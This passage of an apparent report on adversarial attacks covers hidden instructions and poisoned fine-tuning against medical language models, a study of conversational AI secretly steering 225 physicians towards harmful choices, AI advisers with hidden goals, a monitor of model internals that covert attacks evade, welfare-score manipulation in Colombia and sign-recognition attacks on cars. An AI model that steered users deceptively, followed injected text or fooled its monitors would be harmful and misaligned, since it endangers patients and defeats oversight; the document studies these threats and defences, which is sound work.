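PMC-Llama 13B, a model trained on medical text, was the only model that largely resisted the hidden instructions. It recommended the drug combination for only 11.4 percent of patients, which the researchers attribute to its poor ability to follow instructions of any kind. Fine-tuning it on data that included harmful examples raised the figure to 74.1 percent. The fine-tuning attack is mainly a threat from suppliers, because it needed a large share of harmful examples and few outsiders could replace that much of a hospital's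 training data. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off only when about 75 percent of the examples were harmful.

A hospital would find it hard to recognise either attack from the model's recommendations. Even without an attack, the models in the study recommended the vaccine for between 8 and 100 percent of the same patients, so an unusually low rate doesn't prove manipulation. The researchers also asked GPT-4 to tell clean answers from malicious ones, and they reported an accuracy below 1 percent. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so this presumably means GPT-4 recognised almost none of the malicious answers.

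Rewording the input before it reached the model reduced the success of hidden instructions by an average of 33 percent on GPT-4o, but by only 6 percent on Llama-3.3 70B. It reduced the success of the fine-tuning attack on GPT-4o by 43 percent, but by only 10 percent when the attacker adapted by also using reworded inputs in the fine-tuning.

### Tests from 2026

Later experiments put the hostile text where an outsider could more plausibly write it. In October 2026, Sakib and colleagues published tests on 591 questions from the US medical licensing exam. They added one misleading passage to the end of each patient's record and counted how often a correct answer changed to the specific wrong answer the attacker wanted. This happened in 28.7 percent of cases with Qwen3.8-27B and 52.2 percent with the older Llama-3.3-70B. These rates are well below those in the *JAMA Network Open* study, but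 the attack was different and the measure was stricter, so they don't show that newer models are safer. Neither model is a commercial flagship.

They also tested whether several AI "clinicians" discussing a case would catch the false passage. In one such system, the attack succeeded in 26.8 percent of cases with Qwen, slightly less often than against a single model, and in 60.9 percent with Llama, more often than against a single model. This is a common-cause failure, because every participant read the same corrupted record and the discussion could not provide an independent check. With Llama, a majority of the team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of the ordinary records and almost two-thirds of the corrupted ones.

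When Sakib and colleagues showed the planted passage to the same model on its own, and asked whether the patient's findings supported it, the model rejected it in 84 to 89 percent of the cases in which it had earlier been misled. They based a defence on this result:

1. After the system makes a decision, a language model sorts the record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations.
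2. If any of the judgements could have influenced the decision, a model checks each one against the findings alone.
3. The software removes the judgements that fail the check, and the system decides again.

The new defence cut the attack's success rate to 4–7 percent and lowered accuracy on ordinary records by at most 0.4 percentage points. The best existing defences stopped explicit instructions, but a false note claiming expert consensus still succeeded in 31 percent of cases with Qwen and 44 percent with Llama. The new defence was less effective on the *MPIB* cases, where the models wrote recommendations in their own words. It reduced the share of harmful answers there from 27–33 percent to 12–20 percent. It also relies on the findings in the record being true.

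An adversary might instead alter a medical guideline that a model consults. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a choice between a genuine guideline excerpt and a copy with one harmful change. Across 10,500 choices, the models picked the altered copy 40.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. They did worse than guessing on changes such as a wrong dose or a missing allergy warning, picking the altered copy 54 to 62 percent of the time. A missing warning is especially hard to notice because the altered text contains nothing false.

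These tests measure what happens after the hostile text reaches the model, not how often an adversary could get it there, so their success rates are not estimates of how many patients would receive bad advice.

### Whether a doctor would catch the error

Hospitals usually rely on a doctor to review what a model recommends. Goh and colleagues call human approval the "final and most critical layer" of their proposed defence for actions such as changing a record or making a referral. An experiment published as a preprint the day before their article suggests that human approval offers weak protection.

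In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries who worked in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. The physicians made diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymized cases with help from a conversational AI. Without knowing it, each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions. Under one set, the model steered them towards options an expert panel had judged correct, and under the other, towards options the panel had judged harmful.

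| | AI steering towards correct options | AI steering towards harmful options |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

The rates of harmful and correct decisions come from 2,485 decision points. After statistical adjustment, the difference in the rate of harmful decisions was 47 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 43 to 51. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the hostile AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

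The experiment doesn't show that injected text could produce such persistent and skilful steering, because the researchers gave the model its harmful goal directly, which is closer to what a malicious supplier could do. The 47-point gap also combines the harm done by the hostile AI with the help given by the comparison AI, which pushed towards the right answer. Physicians working without AI might have done worse than those with the helpful version. At a bedside, they would also have had the patient in front of them and colleagues to ask. These limitations don't explain why so few physicians noticed anything, and their failure to notice is stronger evidence than the gap against relying on a doctor's approval.

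Training physicians to use AI may not stop wrong advice from misleading them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with optional help from ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious errors in some of the advice available to half of them. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) reports that this group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the group with accurate advice. About 30 percent of the physicians never consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. Bihorac notes that the trial can't show how much the course helped, because all the physicians took it.

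Clinicians can also let harmful AI advice through in ordinary practice, when nobody is attacking the system. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated an AI assistant in 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and 67 of those recommendations, more than half, appeared in the final record despite the clinicians' review. The assistant did remove risks present in the clinicians' own notes in 118 visits, so the clinics had good reason to use it.

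Patients who consult a chatbot alone lack even this protection. *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes a study in which 233 people received AI advice on everyday decisions, such as choosing a weight-loss medication or dealing with criticism at work. Two of the three AI advisers had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option. These two raised the odds that people would prefer that option by roughly five to eight times, yet more than three-quarters of participants still called them helpful.

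Doctors are least likely to notice an attack that leaves something out. Hauke and colleagues made Google's Gemma-3-27B omit diseases from summaries of discharge letters, which is a missed demand. One summary that should have mentioned kidney cancer contained only general reassurance. Two physicians read a sample of the answers without the original letters and flagged almost none of the summaries with omissions. A careful review against the letters would make omissions easier to spot, but doctors often ask for a summary to avoid reading the whole letter.

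Hauke and colleagues had more success when they translated the model's internal activity into plain text and had a second model, which could not see the letter, check that text for signs of manipulation. Against one version of the attack, the second model detected 49 of 50 omissions this way, compared with 2 of 50 when it read only the answers. A hospital could use this method only with a model whose internal activity it can access, which rules out most commercial chatbots.

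The monitor performed poorly in another test, in which hidden text made Gemma recommend a particular blood pressure drug. The most covert version succeeded in all 50 letters, and the answers looked like normal prescribing advice. The monitor flagged only 7 of the 50. On Llama-3.3-70B, it flagged 6 of 50 attacked letters and 6 of 50 unaltered ones.

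## Welfare eligibility scores manipulated to qualify for aid

A welfare eligibility score depends on answers about a family's home, schooling and possessions, so anyone who can change those answers can change the decision. Because the welfare office asks applicants for this information, they can manipulate the score without hiding instructions in a document.

### Colombia's poverty score

From 1994 to 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed poorer households for a register called the SISBEN, which gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100 based on a weighted average of answers to about 24 questions. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance and later for other help, such as food for the elderly. The scoring involved no AI, but a trained model that relied on the same answers would also be vulnerable to manipulated answers.

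The central government wrote the questionnaire and supplied the software that calculated the scores. Each municipality decided when to hold its interviews and processed the answers itself. Sometime after July 1997, the central government explained the scoring formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet.

Camacho and Conover showed in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011) that families' scores then began to cluster just on the qualifying side of the cutoff, which was 47. The 2010 version of their study, which gives the details below, used the records of about 18 million people in urban areas, roughly 40 percent of the population. They plotted how many people had each score in each year. Because poverty varies gradually, the number of people should change little between a score of 47 and one just above it. Before 1998 there was no consistent jump at the cutoff,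 but from then on the number of people dropped sharply just above 47, and the drop grew over the following years.

Camacho and Conover checked several innocent explanations. They worked through the formula's roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers to see whether it naturally produced more scores below 47 than above it, and found no jump there. They also applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to lie. Those scores passed smoothly through 47 both before and after Colombia's 1999 recession, which could have made more families poor. The municipalities had not simply moved on to poorer neighbourhoods either.

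By one rough estimate, about three million people had their scores changed, equal to about a third of the number who should have qualified. The cost was about 7 percent of the health and social security budget.

### Who changed the scores

An applicant, an interviewer, a data-entry clerk or a politician could have changed a family's answers. Camacho and Conover mention stories of people hiding their possessions and borrowing children, but most of their evidence points to local government.

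Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, and most of them matched, so the people responsible had mostly changed the answers and let the software produce the score. The researchers then looked for municipalities where unusually many families had nearly identical answers in the same month. They found about 415,000 such people, of whom 97 percent scored below the eligibility line and 91 percent were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had a score of 31 and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. The same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk had handled all of them, a pattern that applicants copying from their neighbours could not have produced.

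Elections gave Colombian mayors a motive to manipulate the scores. They couldn't serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party's candidate. The jump at the eligibility cutoff was larger where the previous mayoral race had been closer, but only in the six months before an election. There is weaker evidence that the jump was smaller in places with more newspaper readers or more community organisations, both of which would make cheating riskier.

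This evidence is strong for some municipalities but less complete for the country as a whole. The 415,000 people with suspicious answers are only about 14 percent of the estimated three million, so applicants and interviewers may account for part of the rest. But somebody who knew the formula must have been involved in much of the manipulation, because ordinary lying would have lowered scores without producing such a sharp break at 47.

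Before the officials had the formula, some used the register strategically, though not necessarily corruptly. Many people believed that an interview alone would qualify them for aid, and the number of interviews rose sharply before the mayoral elections, with the largest rise in 1997.

The harm done by the manipulation is harder to estimate. In the 1993 survey, people in families at the eligibility line lived on about 49 dollars a month each, compared with 36 dollars for those scoring 25 or less and 682 dollars for those scoring 75 or more. A family slightly above the line was therefore still poor. Camacho and Conover accept that lowering such a family's score could have benefited society if the family needed help. But if politicians chose families for their votes, they spent money that could have gone to needier people. Each family that qualified wrongly was a false activation, and false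 activations on this scale can use up the budget and so cause missed demands.

### Strategic classification

Computer scientists study this problem as a game called strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a school that wants to predict which applicants will do well. The number of books in a child's home is a good predictor, but if the school uses it, parents can buy an attic full of books nobody reads.

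In their model, the designer first publishes a rule f, which gives each record +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A person with true record x can then change it to y at a cost c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so the person makes the change only if they can reach an accepted record at a cost below 2. The designer chooses the rule that gives the largest share of people the correct decision for their true records, after they have made any changes.

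Suppose that aid worth 100 is meant for each household with a true score below 47, and that lowering its score by one point is as bad for a household as losing 20. The household might have to hide possessions or risk a penalty. A household at 49 loses about 40 by getting under the line and comes out about 60 ahead. One at 53 would lose about 120 to get aid worth 100, so it reports honestly. In general, a household gains by misreporting if its true score is less than 100 / 20 = 5 points above the line, so any household with a true score below 52 can qualify.

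The designer can offset this by lowering the cutoff to 42. Misreporting then helps only households below 42 + 5 = 47, exactly the group the aid was meant for. This rule is perfect by the measure Hardt and colleagues use.

| True score | Line at 47 | Line at 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Honest, receives 100 | Honest, receives 100 |
| 44 | Honest, receives 100 | Misreports, left with 60 |
| 46 | Honest, receives 100 | Misreports, left with 20 |
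| 49 | Misreports, left with 60 | Honest, receives nothing |
| 53 | Honest, receives nothing | Honest, receives nothing |

However, households scoring between 42 and 47 now have to misreport to get the aid they are due. If their scores are spread evenly, they spend an average of 50 on misreporting, half the value of the aid. A household at 45 that reports honestly gets nothing, so the defence itself causes a missed demand.

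Two other changes would be better for honest applicants. The office could make misreporting harder, for example by checking documents. If misreporting cost 50 per point, only households within two points of the line would gain by it. Or the office could reduce the aid gradually as scores rise, from 100 at a score of 42 to nothing at 52. Misreporting would then gain a household at most 10 per point and still cost 20, so nobody would do it. A household at 46 would receive 60 by reporting honestly, though one at 49 would also receive 30.

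These calculations assume that everyone faces the same cost. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) describes this as a typical assumption in the field, along with the designer knowing the cost. The line at 42 excludes a household at 46 that faces a cost of 40 per point, because qualifying would cost it 160. An official who can edit a record at a cost of 1 per point can get almost anyone under either line.

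Finding the best rule also becomes harder with more complicated costs. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to get arbitrarily close to the best rule when the cost is "separable", meaning that it equals a value for the new record minus a value for the old one, or zero if the result is negative. The cost in the example above is separable. For costs in general, they proved that even closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) restates this limit.

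### A test with real people in Kenya

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam data with assumed costs of manipulation. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured these costs in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025) by paying people to change their behaviour. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, but not what they said or wrote. The app imitated lenders that set credit limits from such data. At the time, 27 percent of Kenyan adults had a loan of this kind.

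The experiment ran in weekly rounds. In some weeks participants could behave as they liked, which showed their normal habits. In others the app paid them for one behaviour, for example, 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. In the final stage it offered up to 1,000 shillings (about 10 US dollars) if it predicted from their phone use that they were, for example, high earners. Everyone who took part in a round received at least 50 shillings (Björkegren et al., 2026, appendix).

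The researchers used the single-behaviour weeks to estimate the cost of changing each behaviour. They assumed that changing a behaviour by d units costs ½cd², so each additional unit costs more than the last. If a rule pays β per unit, a person gains βd − ½cd², which is greatest at d = β/c. The estimated c was 0.035 for sending texts and 0.480 for making calls. A rule that paid one cent per action would therefore produce about 1 / 0.035 = 29 extra texts a week from a typical person, and about two extra calls.

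The damage comes from some people sending many more extra texts than others. People at the 90th percentile found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th. If everyone sent 29 extra texts, the designer could subtract 29 from each person's count without losing accuracy.

The researchers then built two rules for each characteristic. The ordinary rule used the behaviours that best predicted the characteristic when nobody had a reason to fake them. For the other, which they call "strategy-robust", the researchers predicted how people would respond to each possible rule and chose the one that would work best after people had responded. For income, the ordinary rule gave weight to the numbers of texts sent and received. The robust rule gave almost three-quarters less weight to texts sent, ignored the total number received, and relied mainly on outgoing calls.

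The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two rules and either kept the rule secret or showed them the formula with a calculator for trying out different behaviours. The table gives the typical error in dollars, which is the difference between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them given their true characteristics.

| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
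| Income, secret | 3.55 | 3.53 |
| Income, disclosed | 3.68 | 3.48 |
| All characteristics, secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| All characteristics, disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23 percent across all characteristics. If an office switched to the robust rule when it disclosed its formula, its error would be only 9.3 percent higher than under the secret ordinary rule. Disclosing the robust rule increased its own error by about 11 percent. The robust rule's advantage under disclosure was statistically significant for all characteristics together but not for income alone, where each disclosed rule had fewer than 100 weekly results.

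Neither rule was accurate enough to decide who should receive aid. The typical errors were about as large as the average payment, and the phone data explained less than 3 percent of the differences in income. The experiment shows that allowing for manipulation can help, but not that phone data is a good basis for welfare. It also paid people small sums for appearing rich over single weeks, whereas a poor family seeking aid has far more at stake and years to learn a rule.

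The researchers' model also overestimated how much people would manipulate the ordinary rule once it was disclosed. It predicted an error of 7.78 dollars, but the researchers observed 4.64. Its prediction for the robust rule, 4.02 dollars, was close to the observed error. A welfare office that relied on such a model could distort its formula to prevent manipulation that would never happen.

### Applicants, officials and fraud rings

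A poor applicant, an official seeking votes and a fraud ring all count as adversaries, but their threat models have little in common.

| | Wants | Knows | Can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor applicant | Aid for one household | Rumours, or a published formula | The household's own answers |
| Official seeking votes | Aid for many supporters | The formula | The records of a whole municipality |
| Fraud ring | Money from many claims | What repeated applications reveal | Many real or invented identities |

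For applicants, the designer can use the methods described above: questions that are hard to answer falsely, a gradual reduction in aid and a formula that allows for some exaggeration. Harsh penalties are a poor choice because they also deter eligible people who fear making a mistake. In the example with the line at 42, the "adversary" at 45 is even trying to get the right decision from the system. Hardt and colleagues likewise define gaming as conduct that is neither dishonest nor against the rules, which would cover buying books but not lying about a television. Doctors who choose the billing codes that insurers prefer are in a similar position. This does not settle whether any of these people are attackers under the law.

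None of this would stop an official from changing the records, since false answers to a difficult question are as easy to type as any others. The defence has to be control over the records, with different people responsible for interviewing and data entry, and a central office that checks for identical answers and for scores bunched at the eligibility threshold. Anyone who had checked would have noticed the 45,000 identical scores. After 2003, Colombia also limited interviews before elections in certain municipalities.

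Fraud rings operate on a larger scale and more patiently than individual applicants. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent several months using 30 SIM cards to study a phone lender's decisions, then took $30,000 in one day. Identity checks and limits on repeated applications address this threat directly, whereas a better formula only makes each false claim harder to make.

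If a welfare office treats everyone as part of a fraud ring, honest applicants bear most of the burden of the checks. But an office that sees applicants who exaggerate their need as the only threat leaves its own staff unwatched, and the evidence from Colombia suggests that this mistake can be very expensive.

### Whether to keep the formula secret

The best argument for secrecy comes from Colombia, where the bunching appeared almost as soon as officials learned the formula. The government kept the formula secret when it introduced a new questionnaire in 2003. The Kenyan results also favour secrecy in the short term. Participants who didn't know the rule changed their behaviour in the wrong direction more often than in the right one, and both rules produced smaller errors when the researchers kept them secret.

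However, a secret formula can leak, and Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. The lender's fraudster did this. Municipal offices in Colombia also had the software that calculated the scores, so an official could have tried different answers without seeing the pamphlet. Camacho and Conover cite another study that found applicants manipulating the second version of the register, whose formula was secret.

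Organisations often keep the rule secret and retrain it when they notice that people have adapted. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this in a setting where manipulation does a lot of damage. Each new rule fitted the latest data well but failed once people responded to it, and retraining kept alternating between two kinds of bad rule. Their robust rule avoided most of the error from the start, though the simulation assumed that people behaved as the model predicted and that the designer knew the range of manipulation costs.

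Disclosing the scoring formula helps applicants catch mistakes. A family that doesn't know how the office calculated its score can't tell whether a clerk entered the wrong number of children, so the mistake may go uncorrected. Disclosure also helps expose cheating. Camacho and Conover needed the formula to show that the scores matched the false answers, and that some municipalities had recorded scores the formula could not produce.

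Disclosure also makes access more equal, because under a secret formula, people with a friend in the municipal office are best at guessing what counts. People guess even when nobody tells them. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the study by Björkegren and colleagues, describes an Indonesian experiment in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16 percent in a later survey.

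For welfare, the case for disclosure is stronger, provided that the office first protects its records and tests how easily people can change the answers that affect their scores. Secrecy gives the least protection against officials, who did most of the documented damage in Colombia, because they need access to the system to run it. An office that publishes its formula can still keep secret which applications it will check, so that cheating is risky but families can see how it judges them.

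## Traffic signs hidden from cars or faked for them

Road authorities have to leave their signs where anyone can reach them. Someone who alters a sign, or puts up something that resembles one, therefore controls part of what the cameras in passing cars capture.

### What sign recognition does in cars on sale

Menon (2026) explains in *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)* that traffic sign recognition uses a camera behind the windscreen to read the signs ahead and shows them to the driver on the dashboard. At least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States offer this feature.

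In the European Union, sign recognition is part of intelligent speed assistance, which every new car sold since July 2024 must have, according to the European Commission's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*. A technical annex published by the Council of the European Union distinguishes a warning function, which alerts drivers who exceed the detected limit, from a control function, which tries to keep the car at or below it. Some cars slow down automatically, though the driver can override them. ETSC, a European road safety organisation, complained in *Vehicle safety in Europe takes a giant leap forward* (2022) that the legal minimum allows a system that only beeps and relies on a camera without a digital map as a backup.

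These systems make mistakes even when nobody attacks them. To pass the EU test, a car must recognise the correct limit for 90 percent of a 250-mile route, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. The British testing organisation Thatcham Research tested three cars and also measured their accuracy where the limit changed. Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham Research calls for Intelligent Speed Assist rethink* reports that the worst car was right for 91 percent of the distance but at only 74 percent of the changes. The best car scored 98 and 90 percent.

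In most cars, an altered sign causes the dashboard to display the wrong information, which leads to harm only if the driver relies on it. Drivers who have often seen the wrong speed limit on the dashboard may have learned not to rely on it. Cars that respond to signs by themselves don't have this protection.

### Hiding and appearing attacks

A hiding attack makes a car overlook a real sign. If the sign is a stop sign, the result is a missed demand, because the car should warn the driver or brake and does neither. An appearing attack makes a car detect a sign that isn't there. A false stop sign on a fast road causes a false activation, and a car that brakes for it could be hit from behind. An appearing attack can also cause a missed demand, because a fake sign that shows too high a speed limit stops a speed warning from sounding when it should.

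The best-known experiments date from 2018, when Eykholt and colleagues misled a recognition model by putting printed black-and-white stickers on traffic signs (Ji, Hu and colleagues, *The Outline of Deception*, 2025). *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) reports that their method could make a model read a stop sign as a speed limit. The altered stop sign became the standard illustration of an evasion attack, but the experiments used research models, not the systems in cars on sale. Six other attacks, some earlier and some later, hid or faked signs with printed patterns. By 2024, researchers had tried only two of them on a commercial car, each on a single car model.

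### Thirty attacks on four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test on commercial systems in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They agreed with the manufacturers not to say which car gave which result.

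Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise a 25 mph speed limit, which gave the team five functions to attack. One car could do both. The team tried three published hiding attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) against each function, in two versions each, for a total of 30 combinations. They had no access to the cars' software and used publicly available models to prepare the altered signs. They then drove each car towards each sign three times at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

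| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

In 28 combinations the attack had no effect in any run. In the other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, it succeeded in all three runs. No attack worked on that car's speed-limit function. The original results also predicted poorly which attacks would work. FTE had the highest success rate on research models, and its developers had reported success against an unidentified commercial car, but it failed against all four cars tested here. RP2 had the lowest success rate on research models but worked against one of the four cars.

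The overall success rate of 6.67 percent applies to an attacker who picks an attack and a car at random. A real attacker could test several altered signs in private and use one that works, as Brown and Cox pointed out about terrorists. Two of the six attacks on the vulnerable car's stop-sign function worked every time, which is more relevant to its owners than the overall rate. The team reported this to the manufacturer.

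Three runs are also too few to show that an attack never works. An attack that succeeds half the time would fail all three runs in one test out of eight. Wang and colleagues answer that each drive gave the car several chances to detect the sign, and that the light would have changed during a longer test. They also estimate, less convincingly, that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That share counts all sales of five brands, but they tested only four, with one model from each.

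### How a car remembers a sign

To explain the low success rate, the team looked at what happens after a car detects a sign. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign and waited 20 to 60 seconds. Then they drove past the place where the sign had been.

Three of the four cars still responded to the missing sign in every trial. A speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the spot, and a stop sign stayed on the display until the car passed it. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from one camera frame to the next, typically retains it for less than three seconds after it disappears. These cars had stored the sign's type and location, and they cleared the record only after passing that location, however long that took. Wang and colleagues call this "spatial memorization".

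The car remembers signs it has detected because a driver needs to know about a stop sign until reaching it, even if a lorry briefly blocks the camera's view, and because a new speed limit applies only from the sign onwards. This memory was not designed with attackers in mind, but it changes what an attack has to achieve. An attacker hiding a sign has to prevent every detection as the car approaches, while one faking a sign needs only a single detection.

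### Why hiding becomes hard and faking easy

Suppose a car has n moments at which it could detect a sign, and an attack fools it at each moment with probability p, independently of the others. A hiding attack must succeed n times in a row, so its chance of success is

p × p × … × p = pⁿ.

An appearing attack fails only if it fails at every moment, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Its chance of success is therefore

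1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an attack has a 90 percent chance of working at each of 20 independent moments, it has about a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) of hiding a real sign at all of them, and an almost 100 percent chance of making a fake sign appear at least once. With only a 10 percent chance of working at each moment, it would still have an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of making a fake sign appear at least once.

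The pipeline with two shutoff valves had the same asymmetry, since deliberately triggering a shutoff was easier than disabling the shutoff system. A car that remembers signs is like a pipeline with n such valves, except that the chances to act come one after another.

Real camera frames are not independent. Two frames taken a twentieth of a second apart show the same sign from almost the same distance and in the same light, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the next. In the extreme case, where an attack either works at all 20 moments or fails at all of them, both attacks would have a 90 percent chance of success. The true chance would therefore be between 12 and 90 percent for hiding a sign, and between 90 and 100 percent for making a fake one appear.

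Wang and colleagues deal with part of this problem in their own metric. They divide the approach to a sign into distance ranges and measure the share of frames the attack fools in each. They don't count every frame as a new chance. The number of chances is m = d / (v × t), where d is the distance from which the car can read the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to see a sign before remembering it. If there are k distance ranges and the attack fools a share fᵢ of the frames in range i, a hiding attack succeeds with probability

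f₁^(m/k) × f₂^(m/k) × … × f_k^(m/k).

For an appearing attack, the metric replaces each f with 1 − f and subtracts the product from one. It still treats the m chances as independent, but it allows an attack's success to vary with distance.

The result depends heavily on t, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The tests showed only that one second is enough. The team therefore averaged over values from 0.05 seconds to one second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. For RP2, the formula gives roughly 20 percent at 35 mph if the car needs a full second, and almost zero if a single frame is enough.

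By the same formula, a car at 5 mph has six times as many chances to detect a sign as one at 30 mph. The slow drives in the rooftop tests therefore favoured the cars, and a hiding attack that failed there might do better on a road.

### Success on a model and success on a car

The team then applied the metric to the three hiding attacks, using printed stop signs outdoors and research models instead of the cars. For each attack, the table compares the average share of frames in which it fooled the model with its predicted success against a system that remembers signs. The attacker had full access to the model in the first pair of columns and none in the second.

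| Hiding attack | Frames fooled, full access | Predicted system success | Frames fooled, unfamiliar models | Predicted system success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A hiding attack has to work throughout the car's approach to the sign. With full access, FTE fooled the detector in 89 percent of frames within five metres of the sign but in only 3 percent between 15 and 20 metres, where a car would almost certainly detect and remember it. An average over the whole approach conceals this gap, much as the EU's average over a whole route conceals errors where the speed limit changes.

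Appearing attacks show the opposite pattern. The version of SIB that fakes a stop sign fooled fewer frames than the hiding version, so a comparison by frames alone would suggest that hiding was the greater danger. Yet the faking version's predicted success against a whole system was 87.6 percent with full access and 64.2 percent on unfamiliar models. A success rate measured on a model can therefore greatly overstate the risk of a missed demand in a car and understate the risk of a false activation.

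The predicted success rate for hiding signs from unfamiliar models averages about 13 percent, fairly close to the 6.67 percent on the real cars. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that memory may be a major reason for the low rate. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car that forgot signs within 20 seconds also resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the car whose stop-sign function failed did remember signs. The software in the resistant cars may differ too much from the research models on which the team prepared the attacks, but nobody can tell without access to that software.

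The team left out attacks that make a car mistake one sign for another, as the 2018 stickers did. The effect of such attacks would depend on whether a later detection replaces an earlier one. If it does, the last reading before a speed-limit sign determines what the driver sees. Otherwise, the first reading does.

### What later tests found

The strongest later evidence from real vehicles concerns fake signs. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures that sign-recognition models misclassify as traffic signs. They tested cars from two leading brands, one with a false 5 km/h limit and the other with a false warning of children crossing. They drove past each picture ten times in each position and cleared the car's memory between drives. The car's display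 showed the false sign in 97 percent of drives.

That is far above the 6.67 percent for hiding attacks, which fits the theory, but the comparison is loose because the attacks, cars and signs all differed. The fake speed limit had also fooled a research model in 97.7 percent of frames on a sunny day, so it needed little help from memory. Two of the researchers had also worked on the four-car study, so this is not a fully independent confirmation. The experiment measured what the car displayed but did not test whether it braked.

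People would also notice the pictures in some places. In a survey of 121 people, only 41 percent thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life, although just 21 percent took the pictures for a real sign, compared with 90 percent for a genuine one. Software that looks for suspicious patches and removes them gave little usable protection. The attack still succeeded in 44 to 83 percent of cases against three such defences. The most effective of the three reduced the model's recognition of genuine signs to 4 percent, so it would prevent false activations by causing missed demands almost every time.

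Simulations suggest that fooling a car with a fake sign is not always so easy. In *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), the attackers were simulated pedestrians wearing shirts printed with calculated patterns. When one pedestrian stood by the road, the driving system reported a stop sign about 18 times per run, compared with 10 times for a pedestrian in plain clothes, but the car never stopped because of it. Two pedestrians standing together didn't stop the car either. When the two walked along with the car, it stopped in five of ten runs. It also stopped in three of ten runs when they wore an ordinary picture, and in one of ten when they wore plain clothes. With so few runs, the difference between five and three could easily be chance.

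This result contradicts the idea that one detection is always enough, but not the analysis of cars that keep earlier detections in memory. Some systems act only after repeated detections. In the simulation used to test *AdROD* (2026), a defence for models that detect objects on the road, the car starts to brake only after detecting a stop sign in at least three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. Requiring more detections makes a sign harder to fake but easier to hide. The designer is choosing k in what safety engineers call a k-out-of-n arrangement, and no value of k is best against both attacks. One version of the defence had trouble at high speeds because too few frames contained the sign.

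Wang and colleagues point out that a defence against hiding needs to restore the sign at only one moment, because the car then keeps it in memory, while a defence against fake signs has to succeed at every moment. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a defence that compares the outputs of two models processing the same scene. As a test vehicle approached an altered stop sign, the object-detection model missed it at 25 and 20 metres. A second model, which traces the outlines of objects, still detected it, and the system flagged the disagreement. The researchers had designed that sign to fool only the first model, so the road test doesn't show whether the defence would catch a sign made to fool both.

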